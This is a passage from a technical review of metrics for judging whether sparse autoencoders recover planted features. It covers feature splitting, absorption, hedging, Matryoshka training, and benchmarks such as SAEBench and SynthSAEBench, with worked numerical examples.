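The plan also has a cost of 2(1 − co-activation) per unit of weight. Both duplicates have a co-activation of 0.71 with q, so the average cost is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2. For n equal parts, the cost is 2 − 2/√n, or 1.37 for ten parts. The plan therefore gives full credit for the group but a heavy penalty for the split, so choosing to report only the credit or only the cost in effect decides whether splitting matters.

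Full credit depends on only one duplicate firing at a time. Suppose instead that u3 and u4 both fire at half q's size whenever q fires. Each has a co-activation of 1.0 with q, but energy grows with the square of size, so together they have only half of q's energy. If q has size 3 in the running example, about 40% of its weight then has to go to u1 and u2, which are unrelated to it.

Here too, choosing the group freely can produce a match where none exists. All of a feature's weight must go somewhere, so the set of latents that receive it always gets 100%. In the small problem above, the two latents would have received all of q's weight even if they were unrelated to it, because no others were available. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore require the experimenter to fix the groups in advance or choose them on separate documents. They also define a stricter fraction that counts only weight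 sent to partners below a cost limit. For an even two-way split, that limit must be at least 0.59. A simple random baseline is the group's share of the dictionary's total energy, which is what the group would receive if the plan ignored similarity.

The fraction also depends on which side's total is the denominator. In two SAEs trained on a small language model, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents that both fire on words such as "mom" and "dad". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but that was only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first number alone suggests a nearly exact match, even though the second latent carries about 1.8 times as much energy.

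### When a split is an error

Whether a sub-feature latent is a mistake depends on which features the experimenter lists as planted. Suppose every vector for a dog is the sum of a shared "dog" direction and one of three breed directions, with all four directions equally long and at right angles to each other. The experimenter could list four features ("dog" and the three breeds) or three (each the sum of "dog" and one breed). Both lists generate the same data.

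A dictionary with one latent per sum has an MMCS of 1.0 against the list of three and 0.71 against the list of four. The choice of list also determines whether a dictionary is oversized. One with separate latents for "dog" and each breed is the right size for the list of four but has a surplus latent for the list of three. Scoring the dictionary against both lists is therefore useful when a generator contains a hierarchy. A high score on one list and a low score on the other indicates that the dictionary describes the features at a different level from the low-scoring list, while low scores on both indicate that it failed to learn the features.

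The same question arose about the toy model with two sets of two features. A reader suggested that the SAE succeeded by learning the combinations, since they describe the data more economically. Anders replied that this is a failure if the aim is to recover the known features, as it is when researchers use SAEs to look for the true features of language. Chanin and colleagues are not very concerned about the split between capital and lowercase L, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail may suit the task.

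#### Splits without a clear meaning

Makelov and colleagues found a case that is harder to excuse. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attributes matter for this task: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. They computed a reference vector for each attribute value by averaging the model's activations over sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average.

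The names can appear in only two orders, so the reference dictionary needs just two vectors for their order. In one of the model's attention heads, SAEs trained on these sentences used ten or more latents for it. Each latent fired on a small subset of the sentences with one order, and these subsets barely overlapped and had no clear meaning. If ten such latents divided the sentences with one order equally, none could have an F1 above about 0.18.

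A two-valued attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations, so Makelov and colleagues do not conclude that the SAE failed. The latents were also more similar across random seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so overfitting alone does not explain them.

A toy model shows that training can favour such splits even with unlimited data. The vectors form two clouds in 100 dimensions, centred at distance 2 from the origin in opposite directions, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards each centre. Makelov and colleagues constructed a dictionary of 1,000 latents from random draws and found that it had a lower total loss than the two-latent dictionary across a range of penalties. SAEs trained with many latents also learned solutions in which many were active.

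Noise is a likely reason, because it contributes about 100 to the average squared length of a vector, compared with 4 for the centre, and 1,000 latents can fit some of it. A latent drawn at random from one of the clouds has a cosine of only about 0.2 with that cloud's centre, so a score based on direction would count both planted centres as missing. The result is a warning about planted data with heavy noise and applies less to generators that add only sparse features.

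Makelov and colleagues therefore also test what a group of latents can do. To change one attribute, they remove some latents' contributions from the model's activation and add others, up to a total of k. They then check whether the model predicts the same next word as it does with the real activation from the altered sentence. This test has three safeguards against manufactured success:

- They keep k small, and their main comparison allows only one latent out and one in.
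- They measure how much of the activation the edit removes. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by replacing everything at once.
- They repeat the test with an SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their initial values, and it did much worse.

TopK SAEs came close to the reference dictionary on this test, especially when the researchers searched for the best latents for each edit. Choosing latents by their F1 with the attribute gave weaker results, so some of the SAEs' performance comes from the search. The reference dictionary does not have this advantage, because its vectors for each edit are fixed in advance.

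## A general feature silenced by a specific one

In feature absorption, a latent for one planted feature takes over representing another, whereas in an ordinary split several latents share one planted feature. In the running example, u2, the latent for the specific feature c, takes over representing the general feature p. The fault is easy to miss because reconstruction is perfect and each latent looks correct on at least one of the usual measures.

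### Why training favours absorption

When p and c are active together, the data vector is 3p + 4c. Separate latents for p and c would fire at 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 7λ. Latent u2 alone reproduces the same vector by firing at 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Every time c appears, absorption therefore uses one fewer active latent and reduces the penalty by 2λ, without making reconstruction worse. For a general feature of size a and a specific feature of size b, absorption always lowers the penalty, from λ(a + b) to λ√(a² + b²).

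Even a little absorption lowers the penalty. Suppose the latent for c takes over a share δ of p's size while p's own latent supplies the rest. With unit decoder directions, the two activations add up to:

(1 − δ)a + √(b² + δ²a²)

In the running example, this sum falls from 7 with no absorption to 5.8 at δ = 0.5 and 5 at δ = 1. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al.) proves a similar steady decline for two features of equal size. Its proof lets the specific latent's decoder vector grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the decrease, but the formula above also gives a steady decline for unit vectors. Training that starts from the planted dictionary can therefore reach absorption without passing through a worse solution.

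The saving adds no reconstruction error only if c implies p. If c sometimes appeared alone, u2 would best reconstruct the vector 4c by firing at 3.2, which would leave a squared error of 5.76. An oversized dictionary can avoid this error by using a spare latent, with one latent for p alone, one for c alone and a third for the two together, like the colour-shape latents described earlier. General latents can then fall silent even without a strict hierarchy.

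TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of their k places. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE on 12 planted features, two of them a parent and child, and found clear absorption with k = 2. By their stated probabilities, an average of 2.14 planted features were active, slightly more than k. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90. With a larger k, dictionaries with and without absorption could both have reconstructed the data perfectly, and the loss would not have favoured either one. The test therefore shows absorption only when k is slightly too small.

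### How each measure scores absorption

Latent u1 matches p perfectly by decoder cosine but has a recall of only 0.5, while u2 fires perfectly for c but has a cosine of only 0.8 with it. The cosine between u1 and p would stay at 1.0 even if specific features silenced u1 on 90% of p's occasions. The cosine between u2 and c, by contrast, depends on the sizes of the two features:

b / √(a² + b²)

To pass a recovery threshold t, the specific feature must therefore be at least t/√(1 − t²) times as large as the general one.

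| Threshold | Smallest b/a that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.95 | 3.04 |
| 0.99 | 7.02 |

If c were smaller than p, u2 would be closer to p than to c. So the same absorption can count as a success (u1 by cosine), a partial miss (u1 by F1) or a complete miss (u2 by cosine at 0.9).

A more direct test uses the record of when each planted feature is active. The experimenter computes the general latent's recall separately for occasions when the specific feature is active and when it is not. For u1 and p, recall is 0 when c is active and 1.0 when it is not. For u3, which shares q with a duplicate, recall is 0.5 whether or not c is active. This comparison distinguishes absorption from a split unrelated to another planted feature.

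Recall can still miss partial absorption. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's size in their four-feature toy model, the parent's latent didn't always switch off. With parent and child both at size 1, the latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the parent's size dropped to 0.75, the latent stopped firing. The absorbing latent represents parent and child in a fixed proportion, so the parent's latent corrects the difference. In another test, 5% of the child's activity occurred without the parent, and the parent's latent still weakened to 0.67 when both were active. A test that counts any activation above zero would score most of these cases as correct, but comparing the parent latent's average activation with and without the child reveals them.

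### The first-letter study

The four-feature toy model isolates the cause. The first feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then changed only one thing, making the second feature appear only with the first, and the SAE absorbed the first feature into the second one's latent.

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) needed a feature with a known answer, and chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter, took the model's vector at that word, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter. The probe's direction stands in for a planted direction. They tested hundreds of SAEs, including Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and SAEs they had trained on two other small models,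 and found absorption in every one.

In one SAE from layer 3, for example, latent 6510 fires on words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while removing everything in it except the S component had no significant effect.

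Absorption is much harder to see in the decoder directions here than in the toy model. If latent 1085 combined only the S direction and an orthogonal direction for "short", its cosine with "short" would be 0.993. Chanin and colleagues report that absorbing latents typically have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Under the same assumption, their cosine with the specific feature would be about 0.99 or higher. In a planted test with similar proportions, both latents would have nearly perfect decoder cosines even though the general latent failed to fire on some inputs where its feature was present. This failure would barely lower MMCS or MCC.

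#### Counting cases by their effect on the model

Chanin and colleagues compute an absorption rate for each letter in five steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the sparse-probe method described earlier.
2. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
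4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number the probe classifies correctly.

The cosine requirement is very weak. About 12% of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space would pass it. Chanin and colleagues use it only to avoid running compute-heavy tests on irrelevant latents, so the evidence comes almost entirely from the effect on the model.

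Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, with no clear pattern across layers. In a later replication on a 16,000-latent SAE from layer 12, the rate was 12.7% with 22 latents active on average and 1.0% with 445 active.

These rates are probably too low, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. The method counts absorption only when one absorbing latent dominates and the main latents don't fire at all, so it misses shared and partial absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to another position, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

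### The projection score in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models, replaced the removal test with a calculation that works at every layer. Let g be the probe's unit direction. An active latent contributes zⱼ(uⱼ · g) along it. The method adds up these contributions for the main latents, and separately for other latents whose contribution is positive:

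absorption score = other / (other + main)

A word gets a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents contribute less of g than the model's vector contains. The final score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues had proposed a version of this calculation in their appendix. Karvonen and colleagues adopted it after finding that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were partial or shared among several latents.

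In the running example, let p be the probe direction and u1 its only main latent. When c is active, u1 contributes 0 and u2 contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the score is 1. When p is active without c, the score is 0. The average over all of p's occasions is 0.5, which equals the share of them that u2 has absorbed.

The complete procedure, however, would report no absorption. Adding u2 to a sparse probe for p raises its F1 from 0.67 to 1.0, so the first step would classify u2 as a second main latent. The older method has the same problem, because this leaves no occasions on which every main latent is silent. Both methods can detect absorption only when each specific latent covers just a few per cent of the general feature's occasions. That suits first letters, where the specific features are often single words, but in many planted hierarchies the child features are more common. On planted data,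 an experimenter can avoid the problem by using decoder cosine with the general feature to choose the main latent.

### Does the projection score over-report?

Jakub Dvořák's 2026 paper *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* compared the two approaches on a new property, whether a word is capitalised. The projection measure flagged 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for random directions. The removal measure found no absorption in 727 candidate words on Gemma-2-2B or in 273 on Gemma-2-9B. Dvořák concludes that the projection measure appears to over-report absorption.

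Dvořák ruled out two simple explanations for the zeros. The larger model identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy, so it could do the task. At the same layer, the removal measure detected absorption for first letters at a rate of 4.5%, so the measure could work there. It still detected some when Dvořák made the spelling task harder, so that the model's accuracy matched its accuracy on capitalisation.

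The comparison doesn't test the published SAEBench score, though. Dvořák's projection measure requires a single dominant latent that outweighs its rivals by a factor of three, whereas Karvonen and colleagues add up contributions from many latents and have no such requirement. A zero from the removal measure also doesn't prove that absorption is absent, because that measure misses absorption spread over several latents. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation in this way. The result therefore shows that the two measures disagree on one property in one family of SAEs, but not which measure is more accurate.

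The published settings are a stronger reason for concern because they let any active latent with a slight positive overlap with the probe add to the score. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum share of 0 for the other latents, a minimum cosine of −1 and no limit on how many latents can count. Suppose a main latent contributes 2.9 out of 3, and two unrelated latents contribute 0.2 and −0.1. The formula ignores the negative contribution, so the score is 0.2/3.1, or 0.06, even though the main latent is working almost perfectly.

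These small overlaps can add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an average of 34 active features in 768 dimensions for the planted dictionary in their benchmark. If the probe is one planted direction, and the active features have equal sizes and random overlaps, the positive overlaps from the other 33 features add up to about half of the feature's own size. In roughly half of the vectors, the overlaps have a positive total, so the main latent falls short of the full projection and the vector gets a score of about 0.36. The average score over all vectors is about 0.18, even though the dictionary is correct by construction and has absorbed nothing.

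A trained probe can avoid some of this overlap by pointing away from features that often interfere, so the inflation on real models may be smaller. SAE scores on this test also vary far more than a constant background could explain, ranging from 0.05 to 0.49 in one comparison. Rankings with large gaps are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores. On planted data, the experimenter can score the planted dictionary first and use the result as a baseline.

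Comparing scores between papers is also risky. *AbsTopK* (2025) attributes different settings to SAEBench, a minimum share of 0.4 and a minimum cosine of 0.025, which would exclude many small overlaps. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports an absorption score of 36.3 ± 20.2 for an SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 28.6 ± 13.3 for an alternative design, so both spreads are larger than the difference between the scores. Most results also rely on the same first-letter task, including those in *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical design.

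### Absorption and mixing

A latent that combines two planted features can also come from feature hedging, the mixing that occurs when a dictionary has too few latents. Suppose the dictionary in the running example had only one latent for both p and c. If that latent pointed along p, the average squared error from these two features would be 1.6. The best direction, about 0.74p + 0.68c, reduces the error to 0.50. A latent pointing that way would fire whenever p is active, whether or not c is.

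| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine with p | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Recall of that latent for p | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Best F1 for c | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Encoder and decoder | different directions | same direction |
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | tends to worsen it | tends to reduce it |

Of absorption and hedging, one gives a higher cosine for p and the other gives a higher recall, so an experimenter who reports both measures can tell them apart. A low cosine between u2 and c doesn't distinguish them, because both produce mixed directions.

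Hedging also needs only a correlation between features, whereas absorption needs one feature to imply another, at least approximately. In a toy model with one latent and two features, Chanin and colleagues found in *Feature Hedging* that the latent took on a negative component of the second feature when the two features tended not to occur together. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't remove the mixture in that case or when the features formed a hierarchy, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. A high enough penalty did remove it when the features were positively correlated without a strict hierarchy.

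An oversized dictionary has enough latents for every planted feature, so a shortage of latents can't cause hedging, but having too few active latents can cause a similar fault. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this with five planted features in 20 dimensions, two of them active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with exactly two latents active on average learned all five features. With an average of 1.8 active, the latents for the other four features all contained part of the correlated feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlations were negative, those latents contained a negative component of it.

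In the paper's 50-feature test, described earlier, an SAE trained with five active latents instead of the correct 11 had a squared error of 2.73, while the planted dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The loss can therefore favour the wrong dictionary, and an experimenter who chose between the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct one.

Planted data lets an experimenter change one possible cause at a time:

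- Letting c appear as often without p as with it, at the same overall frequency, removes the reason for absorption in a dictionary with no spare latents.
- Raising the number of active latents to the true average should remove mixing caused by too low a limit.
- Adding latents should reduce hedging but may worsen absorption.

Absorption adds a positive amount of the general feature to the specific latent, so a negative component of that feature in a decoder direction suggests mixing instead.

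### Nested training as a remedy

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by changing the loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) divides the dictionary into nested groups. Each group has to reconstruct the data by itself, and training minimises the sum of their errors. General features are useful in the smallest group, while specific ones can be learned in the larger groups.

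Suppose the smallest group in the running example contains only u1. If u1 does not fire when c is active, the group leaves the vector 3p + 4c unexplained, and the squared error is 25. If u1 fires at 3, the error is 16. Averaged over the data, not firing raises the group's error from 1.6 to 2.5, which outweighs the reduction in the penalty unless λ is very large.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on 20 planted features arranged in a tree, using 20 latents. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents became inactive when their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE kept them active, and its decoder directions closely matched the planted ones apart from small overlaps. The test supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show what nested training does with surplus latents because the dictionary was not oversized.

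"Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders" compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active. The Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption grew with dictionary size in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The two papers' results are not fully independent, because they share authors and the same absorption test.

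The less visible drawback is hedging. The smallest group behaves like a very narrow SAE, so training likewise pushes it to mix features. In the running example, the single latent would reduce the group's error from 1.6 to 0.50 by turning from p towards 0.74p + 0.68c. Preventing absorption can therefore damage the general latent's direction, which absorption leaves intact. A first-letter absorption score would not directly measure this damage.

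*Feature Hedging* proposes a compromise that gives the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Chanin and colleagues tested it on a parent feature with three children. The SAE absorbed the parent when the inner group had no weight, and mixed the children into the parent's latent when it had too much. A weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect dictionary, because the two effects push the encoder in opposite directions and roughly cancel out at that weight.

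On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several tests over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka training, and absorption remained low. But the right balance varies between sets of features, and they found that a single weight cannot always cancel both faults. On planted data, an experimenter can check the balance for each parent by plotting its latent's cosine against its recall as the weight changes.

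## Testing the scores on cases with a known answer

A low score for a trained dictionary can mean that training failed or that the score is misleading. To tell these apart, researchers build a representation by hand, so they know how good it is before scoring it. If the score doesn't match the representation's known quality, the scoring method is flawed.

Joshi and colleagues ran a systematic set of such tests. They drew random values for a set of true factors, which served as the planted features, and computed the learned codes directly from those values instead of training a network. Their scores therefore compared activity rather than directions. They chose which scores to test by reviewing 62 papers, of which 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

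### R² and DCI

R² is the regression score described earlier for groups of latents. Here it is computed from all the codes, tested on new data and averaged over the factors. It shows whether the codes contain the information about the factors, but not how they divide it up, so codes that each mix several factors can still score 1.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It also starts by predicting each factor from the codes, but then examines which codes the predictions rely on. The importance of code j for factor i can be the size of its regression weight. Dividing a code's importances by their total gives its shares pⱼᵢ, and its disentanglement is:

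Dⱼ = 1 − H(pⱼ) / ln N, where H(pⱼ) = −Σᵢ pⱼᵢ ln pⱼᵢ

H is zero when a code matters for only one factor, and ln N when it matters equally for all N. The overall score averages Dⱼ over the codes, weighting each by its total importance. Completeness is calculated the same way for each factor, using its shares across the L codes and ln L in place of ln N. Informativeness measures prediction accuracy, much like R².

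In the running example, regression recovers p's size as z₁ + 0.6z₂, c's as 0.8z₂ and q's as z₃ + z₄, so R² is 1.0. Disentanglement is 0.80, because u2 helps predict both p and c. Completeness is 0.65, because predicting p and q takes two latents each. Duplicates such as u3 and u4 lower only completeness, while absorption lowers both scores. Comparing the two scores can therefore help distinguish duplication from absorption.

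The logarithms make both scores lenient for large dictionaries. If every latent mixed two planted features equally, disentanglement would be 0.37 with three planted features but 0.93 with 16,384. A feature split evenly between two latents has a completeness of 0.57 with five latents in the dictionary and 0.92 with 4,096.

### Adding codes until they outnumber the factors

Joshi and colleagues used five independent factors and 1,000 samples, increased the number of codes to as many as ten times the number of factors, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

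| Type of code | How the codes are built | Main result as codes are added |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | Each code is a rescaled copy of one factor | All scores stay stable |
| Extra nonlinear | One reshaped copy of each factor, plus codes that can combine several factors | R² collapses |
| Superposed | Each code is a weighted sum of the factors | Disentanglement rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Distributed | Several codes together record each factor | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 |
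| Random | The codes are unrelated to the factors | MCC rises if the number of samples stays fixed |

The caption of the summary figure at the start of the paper describes the results differently. According to the caption, MCC rises for mixed codes, disentanglement falls for well-separated ones, and R² is robust. The detailed results contradict the claim about R². In them, disentanglement rises for mixed codes and stays near 1.0 for the well-separated distributed ones. The claim about MCC is plausible, as a calculation below shows.

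**Distributed codes.** With two codes per factor, one records the factor's sine and the other its cosine. With more than two, each code covers one interval of the factor's range, and only one is active at a time, like SAE latents that split a feature by size. MCC can pair the factor with only one code, however well the codes represent it together. For a factor spread evenly over its range, a code that marks the top half has a correlation of 0.87 with the factor, and a code that marks the top tenth has a correlation of 0.52. Disentanglement stays high because each code helps to predict only one factor.

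For superposed codes, the rise in disentanglement is a false positive, because every code is still a mixture. The formula suggests that disentanglement rises because it gives little weight to codes the regression doesn't use. With 50 mixtures of five factors, the regression has many equally good ways to predict each factor, and it may rely on the few codes that happen to lie close to that factor. For random mixtures, the closest of five codes has an average absolute correlation of about 0.68 with a given factor, and the closest of 50 about 0.90. MCC also picks out the closest codes, so it should rise too.

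Adding nonlinear codes leaves each factor's own code in place, so it cannot make the best possible regression worse. The collapse of R² must therefore come from fitting the regression to limited data. One possible cause is that codes such as cubes and products occasionally take extreme values, which can ruin predictions on new samples.

On random codes, the search for the best match inflates MCC, as described earlier. R² stayed near zero throughout, because it doesn't search for a match and its predictions are tested on new data. Disentanglement was moderately inflated when there were many codes per sample.

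The failures were much smaller when codes only moderately outnumbered factors. With 20 factors, 40 codes and 1,600 samples, all the main scores distinguished separated codes from mixed ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no single score is reliable for all types of code when codes outnumber factors. They recommend using several scores and comparing the results with those for a representation that has as many codes as factors.

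The numbers from these tests should not be applied directly to SAEs, because the factors in the tests are not sparse and a trained dictionary is likely to combine several of these code types. The reasons for the failures still apply to SAEs, since they come from the formulas.

#### Factors that occur together

Joshi and colleagues also prove that MCC can approach 1 for mixed codes when the factors are strongly correlated. In their simplest example, two codes both equal the sum of the same two factors. If the factors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, each code's correlation with either factor is:

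√((1 + ρ)/2)

This is the same formula as for a latent midway between two planted directions, except that the correlation between activities replaces the cosine between directions. In the running example, p and c have equal variance and a correlation of 0.67. Two latents that each recorded the sum of the sizes of p and c would therefore score 0.91 for both features without separating them. Decoder cosine doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how often features occur together.

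Disentanglement scores have a related problem when one factor determines another. A flexible predictor can then use either factor's code to predict both, which lowers the score even for perfect codes. Planted hierarchies create a similar risk because an active child feature implies an active parent. An experimenter can measure this effect by scoring the planted dictionary itself.

### Scores on a large planted benchmark

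Hand-built codes show how a score can fail, but not which failures matter for trained SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, provides trained examples. Its feature hierarchy has two properties beyond those described earlier: sibling features never occur together, and a child feature's size grows with its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million vectors each, with an average of 15 to 45 latents active. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features.

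Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published these results for an average of 25 active latents:

| Design | Mean F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 78% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 80% |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 79% |
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 77% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 84% |

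Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction but the worst F1 and uniqueness, while the standard SAE has the worst MCC. Matching Pursuit's encoder chooses the latent closest to the data vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. This flexibility appears to let it exploit accidental overlaps between planted directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlaps by packing the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less variance.

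F1 is also much more sensitive than MCC to the number of active latents. Reducing the average number from 25 to 20 raised BatchTopK's F1 from 0.73 to 0.82 but barely changed its MCC. Across the benchmark, more active latents meant higher recall but lower precision, because latents also fired when their features were absent.

Logistic-regression classifiers trained on the true labels reached a mean F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Part of their advantage over the best SAE may come from the scoring, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each classifier's cut-off to maximise F1 but counted any SAE activation above zero as firing.

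SAEs have since closed this gap. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 blog post, Chanin describes having the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 propose, code and test new designs on the benchmark in a loop. The best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Bart Bussmann, a co-developer of Matryoshka SAEs, replied that a similar experiment had reached an F1 of 0.989. Chanin suspects that some of the improvement is specific to this one synthetic model, and tests on language models have so far been inconclusive.

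MCC remained well below 1 even though the latents fired almost perfectly. To find the limit, Chanin trained a 4,096-latent decoder on the true activations, and its MCC reached only about 0.87. A likely reason is feature hedging, since 12,288 planted features have no latent. An oversized dictionary has more latents than true features, so this reason doesn't apply and 0.87 is not a ceiling there.

MMCS includes planted features that have no latent, while MCC leaves them out, so scores are harder to compare between papers. An SAE with an MCC of 0.75 on this benchmark would have an MMCS of about 0.29 if the features without a latent had chance-level matches. Korznikov and colleagues report an MMCS of 0.32 for BatchTopK on this benchmark with 20 active latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an MCC of 0.75 at the same sparsity. These numbers alone are not evidence that one group's SAE recovered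 its features better, though the two groups' training settings may also differ.

#### The same formulas with an oversized dictionary

The benchmark's formulas also work for a larger dictionary, but MCC would then average over planted features, while mean F1 would still average over latents. The table shows the formulas' results for three hypothetical dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, twice the number of planted features.

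| Dictionary | MCC | Uniqueness | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect latent per feature, plus 16,384 that never fire | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two exact copies per feature, each firing on half of its occasions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Four copies for half of the features, all firing correctly, and none for the rest | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Mean F1 is highest for the dictionary that misses half of the planted features and lowest for the one that contains a perfect latent for each. Averaging the best F1 for each planted feature corrects this. The dictionary with the perfect latents then scores 1.00, and the other two score 0.67 and slightly above 0.50.

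### Perfect and damaged dictionaries

On real language models, researchers have to use proxy scores instead of these recovery scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses SynthSAEBench to test whether the proxies track true recovery. Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven sparsity levels) and added four controls. One was a perfect dictionary containing the 4,096 most common planted features and their exact activations. The other three were damaged, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions.

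Chanin tested three proxies:

- **Sparse probing** measures the accuracy of a classifier limited to k latents.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures whether related classifiers are unaffected.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on data where two properties always occur together, then removes the latents linked to the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears.

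The table shows the rank correlation between each proxy and the true scores across the 35 trained SAEs. All the tasks involve features common enough that we would expect the SAEs to learn them, and each probing task tests for a single feature.

| Proxy | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
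| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing is the most consistent of the three. It tracks MCC better than F1 does, probably because the classifier can learn its own cut-off and ignore weak, mistaken activations, which F1 counts as errors. But it does not distinguish good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCCs varied widely.

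SCR failed the clearest test because, with ten latents removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that the perfect dictionary represents a single feature with one latent, so removing ten also removes nine unrelated ones. This could also explain the negative correlation at 500, since a better SAE should concentrate each feature in fewer latents. SCR's correlation with MCC also varied with the data, ranging from −0.10 to 0.90 across other versions of the benchmark, each with only five trained SAEs.

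Chanin also damaged a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling its decoder directions. The sparse probing score barely changed, going from 0.858 to 0.857. The shuffling also had no measurable effect on automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when it fires. Both tests use only the encoder's activations, so they cannot detect a damaged decoder. TPP and SCR fell to about zero. The score on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity without changing others, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

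MCC cannot detect a shuffled decoder either, so the correlations above don't rule out this failure. A dictionary with a shuffled decoder could score well on both MCC and sparse probing even though its latents add the wrong directions to the reconstruction. The two scores agree across trained SAEs partly because training keeps the encoder and decoder aligned.

None of the 35 SAEs was oversized, so the study does not show how well the proxies work when several latents share a feature. A single sparse-probing result at k = 16 could hide the fact that a feature is divided among 16 latents, so an experimenter would need to compare several values of k, as in the first-letter study.

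### Which score answers which question

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests comparing decoder directions first, then checking whether the matched latents fire when they should, and finally computing MCC from the activations. This order helps locate a fault. MCC alone can't distinguish an SAE that activates the wrong ten latents from one that activates all 100 and relies on differences in activation size. In the paper's experiments, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, with a precision of about 0.1.

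The table below extends this approach to oversized dictionaries. MMCS, MCC and the reverse average use decoder cosine, and "best F1" is the highest F1 any single latent has with a given planted feature. The table omits R² because a dictionary can have duplicates, splits, absorption and leftover latents and still contain enough information to predict every feature.

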